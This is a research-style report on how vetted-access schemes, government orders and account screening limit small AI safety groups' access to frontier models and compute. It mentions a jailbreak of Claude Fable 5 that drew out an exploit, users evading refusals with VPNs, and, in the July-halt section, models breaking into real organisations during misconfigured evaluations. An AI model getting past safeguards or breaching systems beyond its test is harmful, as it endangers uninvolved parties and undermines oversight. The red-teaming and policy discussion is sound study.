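With vetted access, a developer checks users and then lifts some of a model's restrictions for them. OpenAI has several such programs for biology. The most exclusive, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI", which apply through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for abuse.

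An unaffiliated researcher cannot join this scheme. A start-up might sign a service agreement, but a new customer with a tiny budget may struggle to be selected.

A second scheme doesn't require an existing agreement. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with authority to represent an organisation applies, proves their identity and affiliation, and describes research that fits the organisation's mission.
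2. The applicant confirms which safeguards the organisation has. These include ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged staff, and a named person who watches for insider threats.
3. If OpenAI approves, the organisation can use its mainline models for the work in its application, which may include vaccine development, genomics or biosecurity.
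4. The organisation oversees its own users and tells OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time.
5. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion. Unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this, the organisation must also cover claims from third parties that result from use in breach of the terms.

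A pharmaceutical company probably has most of these safeguards already, but a two-person biology start-up can't easily separate duties or keep a complaint anonymous. OpenAI asks applicants to tick the statements that apply, so a missing safeguard may not rule a small firm out. The firm still has to convince a reviewer without the usual paperwork.

OpenAI also has a family of models for biologists, called GPT-Rosalind. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that it launched only for vetted American business customers such as Amgen and Moderna. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for evidence of public benefit, good governance and tight security, and the person applying has to pass a government ID check.

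GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approval for one tier or product doesn't carry over to another, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. After approval, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and prices, activate access and give each user permission.

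Laboratories at American universities have a separate Academic Plan, which doesn't include access through the API, the interface that lets researchers' own software send queries. Under this plan, the virology team could use GPT-Rosalind in OpenAI's own applications but couldn't build the model into its automated test. A British team couldn't use the plan.

The virology team may not need vetted access. If it wants to know what a member of the public could learn from a chatbot, it should test the ordinary version with all its filters. It needs a version with fewer filters only to measure what the model could do if someone got past them. Even then, OpenAI's special programme would still block weapons-related answers, so the team could not measure the most dangerous capabilities.

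A small group with a defensive project can also apply for sponsored access. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. The early partners Buntz names are established institutions such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also invites researchers and "mission-driven organizations" to apply for free API use. This would solve the virology team's problem if OpenAI considered the team's test defensive.

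### Vetted access in cyber-security

*Trusted Access for Cyber* is the only one of OpenAI's vetted schemes that individuals can apply to. In June 2026, it had three levels. The default was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved users got the same model with more precise safeguards for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix had worked. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for work that involves attacking a system with its owner's permission.

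Applicants describe their work and the account they plan to use, and OpenAI may ask for proof of identity. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cyber-security more widely, which favors a big bank over a doctoral student. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI still blocks some requests, and users blocked by mistake can send the details to its support staff.

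OpenAI has since launched newer models and moved applications to a scheme called Daybreak, so the levels may have changed. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks organisations for more information about who they are and what they do, and acknowledges that these checks won't stop all misuse.

The two-person start-up that finds security flaws could probably get through this process, but OpenAI allows vetted access only for internal work. The founders could use the less restricted model to develop and test their tool, but not to run the product they sell. That product would have to use the default model, which blocks more requests, or some other model. A university group that only wants to publish a paper doesn't have this problem.

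The table shows where the two kinds of applicant with the least institutional backing stand.

| Scheme | Unaffiliated researcher | New start-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher credits | Not eligible | Only if OpenAI accepts it as a research organisation |
| Anthropic safety credits | Can apply | Can apply with a safety project |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Could apply until 25 September | Could apply until 25 September |
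| OpenAI's special programme for life sciences | Not eligible | Needs a service agreement first |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Not eligible without an organisation | Can apply, but may lack the expected safeguards |
| OpenAI's trusted access for cyber-security | Can apply as an individual | Can apply for internal use only |

Academic status doesn't always qualify a researcher for access either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is only for faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years, so it excludes doctoral students, who do much of the work in this field.

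### The June order on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cyber-security programme.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order didn't bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

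A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government didn't publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often done so to stop sales of chip technology to individual Chinese companies, but Just Security calls an order against every foreign national unprecedented.

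Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an order restricting access by nationality can also apply to foreign staff who reach a model indirectly, through other software. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American university laboratory with one Canadian doctoral student would therefore have had to find every shared tool that called Fable 5 and keep the student from using it.

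The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. This is the company's own account, and because the order is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the government had further reasons for concern.

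The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after what Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes as an 18-day standoff. Groups that used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services. On 30 June, the company was still seeking approval for more of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

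Any team partway through testing Fable 5 lost access to it along with everyone else, although the order wasn't aimed at safety research. Researchers with credits could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, but that is little use for studying whether Fable 5's safeguards work.

Some of the order's effects continued after it ended. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but, the company admits, also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests it knew were probably benign. The two-person start-up's security tool would now have requests blocked more often than in the first three days after the launch. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so a group running an automated test has to record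 every notice to avoid attributing Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

The affair could also discourage researchers from reporting what they find. Amazon's researchers did what red-teamers are supposed to do, and their report led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A small group that depends on a developer's goodwill might hesitate to report a minor jailbreak.

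To reduce this risk, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be rated on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could discover them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Anthropic has also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. However, a shared scale wouldn't bind the government, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own failures look minor.

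### The July halt to cyber evaluations

Anthropic itself caused the next interruption by halting external cyber evaluations on 23 July, though it has since lifted the halt. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) covers both the halt and a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. A week after the halt began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These incidents probably explain the timing of the halt.

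This measure targeted testing itself. In June the government worried about what users might do with a model, whereas here the test could harm uninvolved people, so stopping for a few weeks seems reasonable. It would still have set back an outside group with a fixed grant and a report due in August, since no other company could supply the same model.

### The UK institute's lost access

On 7 July, a week after the June order ended, the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that the warning covered space and quantum computing as well as AI. The committee asked ministers to explain how the country would depend less on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems, and called for an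 overall plan.

The committee's warning soon seemed to come true. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In September it didn't get early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although similar American bodies did. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

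On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report cited by ITPro, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it at the start of September. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or it may have allowed British tests once the American ones were finished.

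The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which credits The Telegraph. LBC also says the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of a request from Washington, while ITPro reports only that Anthropic declined to submit the model. Either way, the institute was without access for about a month.

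Of the three interruptions, this one was aimed most directly at outside safety research. It was based on the tester's country, and nobody suggested that the institute's tests were dangerous or that the institute might misuse the models. If American officials wanted to find serious flaws before anyone else saw the models, the request did serve a purpose unrelated to rivalry. But it treated a close ally with long-standing testing arrangements much like any other foreign customer.

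Few small groups lost anything directly, because they don't get unreleased models anyway. Anthropic gives those models only to a very limited number of testing partners, and its researcher credits don't cover them. The institute also had a minister to lobby for it, unlike a start-up in Leeds with a suspended account.

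## What screening costs a small group

Screening can burden a small group even if the supplier approves its request. Someone has to fill in forms and answer questions while the project waits, and the supplier may still cut off access before the work ends. Some researchers avoid topics that could trigger a flag. Others can't get access at all because they lack an institution, a legal department or the right nationality. These problems affect start-ups, university groups and independent researchers differently.

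| Cost | Start-up | University group | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Founders do paperwork instead of building the product | A research office may handle contracts, but academics and students write the technical case | The researcher does all of it, often unpaid |
| Delay | Uses up investors' money | Uses up the grant and can make a student miss a deadline | Can outlast a short fellowship or savings |
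| Losing access midway | Customers may lose their service | A thesis or dataset stays half finished, unless the university's own machines will do | One personal account may hold the whole project |
| Topics avoided | Founders choose products that their suppliers clearly allow | Supervisors steer students towards safer subjects | The researcher has nobody to help fight a suspension, so has more reason for caution |
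| Exclusion | Has no compliance staff or track record | Foreign students and staff may fail nationality checks | Has no institution to vouch for the work |

When a group avoids a topic, people outside the group lose out too. A university group that drops its study of how fine-tuning removes safeguards can publish something else, but the companies that release open-weight models don't find out how well their safeguards resist fine-tuning. Large developers avoid many of these problems when they study their own models, because their staff don't need another company's permission.

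### An invented example

Suppose a university group spends 60 hours applying for compute and meeting the supplier's conditions, and its staff cost $60 an hour. That work would cost $3,600, or 18% of a $20,000 cloud credit. For a company with a $10 million compute budget, the same work would cost about 0.04% of the budget. The company might well face more questions, but even ten times as many hours would cost only about 0.4%.

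Small awards are worth very little staff time. The $1,000 model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offer would cover the value of less than 17 hours of work at this group's rate. If half of all applications failed, an applicant who spent more than about eight hours on each one would lose money on average.

Delay would cost the group much more than the paperwork. Suppose it has a one-year grant that pays one full-time researcher, and the compute arrives three months after the grant starts, which could happen with a full NAIRR request. Paying the researcher for those 13 weeks, at 40 hours a week and $60 an hour, costs $31,200, nearly nine times the cost of the paperwork. The researcher can spend some of that time writing code and running small tests, but if only half of it is useful, the group still loses $15,600.

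A conference deadline can lengthen the delay. If the project takes eight months and the deadline falls at the end of month nine, a group with immediate access can submit with a month to spare. A group that waits three months for access finishes at the end of month eleven and misses the deadline. If the next suitable deadline is six months after the first, the group submits at the end of month fifteen, three months after the researcher's salary has run out. The results may also be out of date by then, since refusal rates can change sharply between versions of a model, as they did with Claude Opus.

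A start-up with $300,000 that spends $30,000 a month has ten months to find customers or new investors, and a three-month wait uses up nearly a third of that. An independent researcher on a six-month grant would lose half that time.

### Evidence on blocked researchers

There is little public evidence that screening has blocked or slowed safety researchers, and it consists mostly of individual cases. The best-documented cases of 2026 are the June order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic's July halt to external cyber evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute's loss of early access to new models. These cases are strong evidence that researchers can lose access partway through a project, but they give little indication of how often suppliers turn down an ordinary small group.

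Established evaluators also work under tight limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to frontier models still depends on developers' discretion, and that pre-launch access has rarely started more than a few weeks before release. Its examples of deeper access involve American and British government institutes and two well-known non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. The paper is useful as a description of normal practice, but it doesn't count refused requests.

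Poor access also has causes other than screening. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that companies alone hold their user logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. A researcher could pass every check on identity and purpose and still not see any of these.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed recent record of blocked scientists, five case studies of its own users whose biology work it considered potentially dangerous. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning activity over 30 days and described the people in the case studies as "working scientists". One user wanted help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.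 *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that after Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs. Anthropic banned some accounts and limited others to older models.

These cases are good evidence that Anthropic cuts off practising scientists, but weak evidence that it blocks legitimate research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the users had hidden their location and purpose, and that the company couldn't tell whether they meant harm. At least one had connected from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A ban in such a case may be based on both location and subject, and outsiders can't separate the two because Anthropic hasn't named the scientists. Researchers who hide nothing also face limits. Leong reports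 that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology queries entirely.

The evidence for mistaken suspensions is weaker still. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, chasepd describes losing every Anthropic service at once after an automated system flagged what chasepd says was legitimate security work. Anthropic also blocked chasepd from opening a new account with the same phone number. An independent researcher in that position would have to move the whole project to another company's model.

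The forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* reports that Anthropic suspended a company's entire team account without giving a reason. The company's software could still send queries through a separately billed account, but its administrators couldn't view usage or bills because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban. Both reports are one-sided and unverified, and neither concerns an AI safety study. They illustrate what a suspension can be like, but not how common mistakes are.

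In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Yong and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith safety tests because some researchers fear suspension or legal action. According to VentureBeat, they knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, and said Midjourney had suspended the most accounts. Their named example was a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who lost his Midjourney account after sharing images made with the service.

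About 350 researchers signed a related open letter requesting basic protections and fairer access, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal. The signatures are reasonable evidence of concern among researchers, but not of how many projects anyone abandoned. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research and research on model vulnerabilities, according to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post about the paper. At other companies, according to the same post, researchers have to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk breaking the rules.

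Researchers have measured the effects of screening more thoroughly in other fields.

### Pathogen laboratories after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it a forged letterhead with his home address. The supplier accepted this and shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delay and described his experiments. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces American controls on dangerous pathogens to this case.

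The first rules, in 1997, covered laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American targets in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed pathogen. Laboratories had to register, and staff needed a security check by the Attorney General. The law barred several groups from access to these pathogens, including most nationals of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism.

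Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage to research by counting papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 and comparing the counts with research funding. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. The first two columns of figures are theirs, as Morse reports them, and the last is calculated from those two.

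| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarise this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on the listed pathogens. Part of that increase would probably have happened without the rules, because the control also became more expensive. Dividing by the control's increase leaves roughly a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

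Even the adjusted figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that the study didn't account for changes in the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities had also begun charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed their original framework, but his objections are sensible. Funding also grew very quickly after the attacks, and a rapid increase in funding may produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules.

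In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says some scientists told her that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Others had diverted research money to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for access to a top-security laboratory in 1998. After the rules changed, new staff needed six to nine months to start training in a less secure one, partly because the Army had added its own checks. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers working with listed pathogens said they had to pay for security upgrades from research funds. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

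Dias and colleagues found that the field as a whole grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more organisations working together. Research didn't become centralised around a few gatekeeper institutions, contrary to expectations. However, authors left the field faster than before, which didn't happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some may have been graduate students who moved on after their degrees.

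Foreign collaboration grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. This work was less dangerous than research on the live pathogen, so the decline may mean that researchers or their partners became more cautious than the rules required. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in which topics funders preferred.

A small AI group could face similar waits for clearance and might also have to pay for compliance from its research budget. Nationality checks would affect the same kinds of people, especially foreign doctoral students. But checking a compute request doesn't require guards or new walls, so there is no reason to expect costs to rise fivefold.

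The growth of pathogen research is also a poor guide to what would happen in AI safety, because the US government funded it heavily while tightening the rules. Small AI groups aren't assured of a similar increase in compute. The study isn't informative about independent researchers either, since few people without an institution could have worked safely with Ebola even before 2001.

### Data protection and small suppliers

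Websites use outside technology suppliers to sell advertising, show videos and count visitors, and these suppliers often receive personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018, limits this sharing and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. A cautious website owner might therefore drop some suppliers.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured which suppliers websites kept. They listed the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, which came to about 28,000 after removing duplicates. Software opened each site's home page as if from France and recorded which suppliers the page contacted. They scanned the sites once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December.

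Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. Both measures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, though the advertising market was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

Johnson and colleagues had no good control group, because sites outside the EU also changed how they treated European visitors. They scanned sites only once before the deadline, so they couldn't measure the existing trend, although other data suggest that sites had been using more suppliers. The drop in the first week is therefore more convincing evidence than the later recovery. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have brought suppliers back because they saw little risk of punishment.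 The study measured only how many sites used each supplier, not prices or profits.

The preference for well-known names could extend to compute. Chip sellers now have to judge foreign data centres' customer checks, and they may prefer large operators with lawyers and standard paperwork. That would leave small data centres, and the start-ups that rent from them, with fewer chips.

Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because fines are based on worldwide revenue, so even a little European business could put a lot of money at risk. A cloud provider with only a few customers who need extra checks may drop those customers for a similar reason.

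The comparison is weaker on who is harmed and for how long. The GDPR study covers suppliers losing business, while most small research groups are customers. A website can also restore a supplier by changing some code. If a cloud provider turned away a doctoral student and relaxed its policy six months later, its customer numbers might recover fully, but the student would still have lost six months.

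### Banks and small customers

Banks, like cloud computing providers, check their customers. American banks must verify identities and report suspicious transactions. Some banks close or refuse accounts to avoid trouble with regulators, even without evidence against the customer. The industry calls this de-risking.

The most useful figures here come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. For GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), it surveyed a sample of 406 banks about money transmitters, the businesses people use to send money to relatives abroad, among other things. Of the 86 banks that had such customers and answered the question, 40 had closed at least one of their accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Banks could give several reasons:

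- 30 had reported suspicious activity on the accounts.
- 28 hadn't received information they needed from the customer.
- 18 worried about the bank's reputation.
- 12 said that compliance costs made these customers unprofitable.

Closures were rare as a share of all accounts. Banks reported closing 1,098 money-transmitter accounts in 2016, compared with about 41,000 open ones, a rate of under 3%. That rate is approximate because slightly different sets of banks reported closures and open accounts. A single very large bank made more than half of the closures. The overall response rate was 46.5%, and GAO warns that the closure figures don't represent all American banks. Many closures may also have been justified, especially those that followed reports of suspicious activity.

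Counts of closed accounts leave out customers who never got one. GAO, whose sample included 115 banks near the Mexican border, estimated that 80% of banks in that region (±11 percentage points) limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew more attention from regulators (RegReport, 2018).

Small customers seem to have had the most trouble. The trade publication Vixio reports that the industry told the US Treasury that only small money transmitters still had serious problems getting bank services, while large ones no longer faced widespread refusals. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports a survey of American non-profits working abroad, in which 37% had experienced delayed transfers, 10% had been unable to open an account and 6% had lost one. Banks could also ask for more paperwork than was useful,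 and ACAMS Today describes one that requested the passports of board members' parents.

Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the checks. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021), bank representatives said they limited services largely because of their efforts to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021), in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found considerable evidence against blaming mainly those rules. Banks have other reasons to drop a customer that brings in little money.

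The same calculation could apply to a small cloud account, which even an inexpensive check can make unprofitable. In an invented example, checking a customer takes five hours of a compliance officer's time at $60 an hour, or $300. A provider that makes a 10% profit on a $1,000 account would lose $200 on that customer. At the same margin, the check would use up only 3% of the profit on a $100,000 account.

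Cloud providers could also rate customers by broad category, as some banks have. Official guidance told banks to assess each money transmitter individually, but GAO found several banks with written policies that rated all money transmitters as high risk. If a cloud provider treated cyber-security research the same way, the two-person start-up would be rated high risk whether or not it kept its attacks inside a sealed test environment.

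Cloud providers have less reason than banks to drop customers over safety. Government examiners inspect how banks check their customers, but American cloud providers have no comparable duty to screen AI safety research. Foreign data centres that import American chips are now closer to the banks' position, though the November rule concerns who owns their customers and where those customers are located.

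Groups that lose cloud access may also have alternatives. A university group can run small open models on a few gaming graphics cards, while a charity without a bank can't easily pay staff overseas. But a team testing one company's closed model has fewer options than the charity, because the charity can apply to another bank.

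## Does screening concentrate capability in large developers?

Screening concentrates capability if it takes more away from small groups than from large developers. The answer depends on whether "capability" means building a frontier model, using one, or checking one independently.

Building a frontier model takes a large staff and thousands of chips running for months, while using one takes an account, money for queries and few enough blocked requests to finish the work. The two-person start-up that looks for security flaws needs this access if its product runs on a model that another company trained. Checking a model independently means finding out what it can do, and whether its safeguards hold, without the developer controlling the results. The virology team that tests chatbots for hazardous advice does this.

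Screening can matter a great deal for who does safety testing and hardly at all for how many companies can train a frontier model. Suppose people run 100 serious safety tests of closed models in a year, 60 inside the companies and 40 outside. If screening stops ten of the outside tests, the outside share falls from 40% to 33%, but the number of companies that can train a frontier model stays the same.

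The argument that screening concentrates capability has four premises:

1. Cloud providers and allocation schemes restrict small groups more than they restrict developers that run their own compute.
2. The restricted work adds to capability, in whichever sense is at issue.
3. Small groups lack an adequate substitute for what they lose.
4. Screening has a large effect compared with price and scarcity.

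All four have to hold for the same sense of capability. It isn't enough to show that screening burdens start-ups and that only a few companies train frontier models, because the cost of training alone might explain why so few do.

### Who controls the compute

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies holds. US export rules probably explain part of that gap.

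OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, get almost all their compute from cloud providers, so they don't own or run it in the sense the argument assumes. They depend on a supplier, as does a doctoral student with a $1,000 credit.

Their contracts are very different from the student's. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a filing for its planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the compute deals it names at roughly $800 billion in total. One of them, with SpaceXAI, is worth up to $120.5 billion, and either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. Amazon's standard agreement, by contrast, let Amazon suspend an ordinary customer's account immediately.

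Anthropic's suppliers also benefit from keeping it supplied. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, resell its Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of early 2026. SpaceXAI also develops frontier models and could withdraw that capacity with three months' warning, so even a very large developer is exposed to a rival's decision, although Anthropic would have time to react and the money to hire lawyers.

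Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity at the end of 2025 into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which is 1,250 times the number of H100-class chips in NAIRR's catalogue. It also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so the two-thirds of compute held by the big owners overstates how much frontier developers have.

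How a developer divides its compute matters as well as how much it has. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same filing to calculate that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. That share includes serving free Claude users, which Tom's Hardware counts separately.

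| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

By this estimate, at least 66% of the spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The estimate measures dollars rather than chip-hours, and Anthropic may not be typical. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

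Anthropic runs all this compute as a single shared pool. Its staff need only their colleagues' approval to test whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. A university group that wants to run the same test has to apply to NAIRR, a cloud provider or a model developer, and sometimes to more than one. Large developers do restrict themselves, and Anthropic reports that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. They can also be overruled, as Anthropic was by the June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For everyday research, though, screening burdens small groups more than large developers, whether or not the developers own their chips.

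### What the restricted work would add

Screening projects for danger has little effect on who can build a general frontier model. If suppliers approved all the flagged projects, none of the groups behind them would come noticeably closer to training a rival to Claude.

Small groups might still contribute ideas that larger companies use. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. However, the inventors worked at Google, so the example shows that a breakthrough needn't take unusual amounts of compute, but not that breakthroughs usually come from small groups. A new model design is also unlikely to trigger a subject flag.

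Specialised models are an exception. Sastry and colleagues note that some narrow AI systems perform impressively with much less compute than frontier models. A small laboratory could realistically build a model that predicts how viruses evade immunity, but a screen on pathogen data could prevent it from doing so. Screening could well leave only a few approved institutions building new models in that field.

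The use of models is more exposed to concentration. OpenAI lets the two-person start-up use a less restricted model only for internal work, but that rule would not stop OpenAI from putting the same model into its own security product. A large security company could spread the cost of a blocked request or a long application over many customers.

A developer's own staff also benefit from using models before release. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) observe that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of the public. Citing OpenAI's figures, they report that the median researcher there gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. A developer may hold a model back for commercial reasons, because it lacks the chips to serve it, or because safety checks aren't finished. When safety checks delay release, lengthening them protects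 the public but also extends the period in which only the developer can use the model.

Access restrictions directly reduce the capability of outside groups to check models independently. If a developer suspends a team halfway through testing a model's safeguards, that model gets one fewer outside test. This is a loss even if the team would not have gone on to invent anything.

### What open-weight models can replace

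Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is close enough for many purposes. A group can use an open model to develop an interpretability method, practise removing safeguards, or build a benchmark and check that the scoring works. If the group runs the model on its own machines, no supplier reads its prompts.

The four-month lag is between the general abilities of the best open and closed models, and the best open models tend to be large. An open model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the group would need at least 13 just to load it. The typical academic's four GPUs can run only much smaller models, which are further behind. Renting more chips solves the memory problem, but then a cloud provider's terms apply again.

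Other closed models can also be substitutes, but Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may rely on the same cloud company, chip-maker or sales platform. A start-up that switches developers after a dispute over one model could still depend on the same cloud provider.

Some safety work has no substitute at all:

- A test of whether a closed model's safeguards resist attack has to use that model with its actual filters.
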